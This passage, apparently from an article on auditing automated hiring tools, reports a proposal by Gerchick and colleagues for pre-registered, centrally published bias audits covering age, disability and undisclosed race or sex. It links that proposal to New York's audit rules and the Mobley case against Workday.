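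Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency publish every audit in one place. Auditors would cover more characteristics, including age and disability, and explain how they combined the data. They would also report how the tool treated people who did not state their race or sex. If New York had required such audits from the start, Mobley's lawyers might have had figures by age before requesting anything from Workday.
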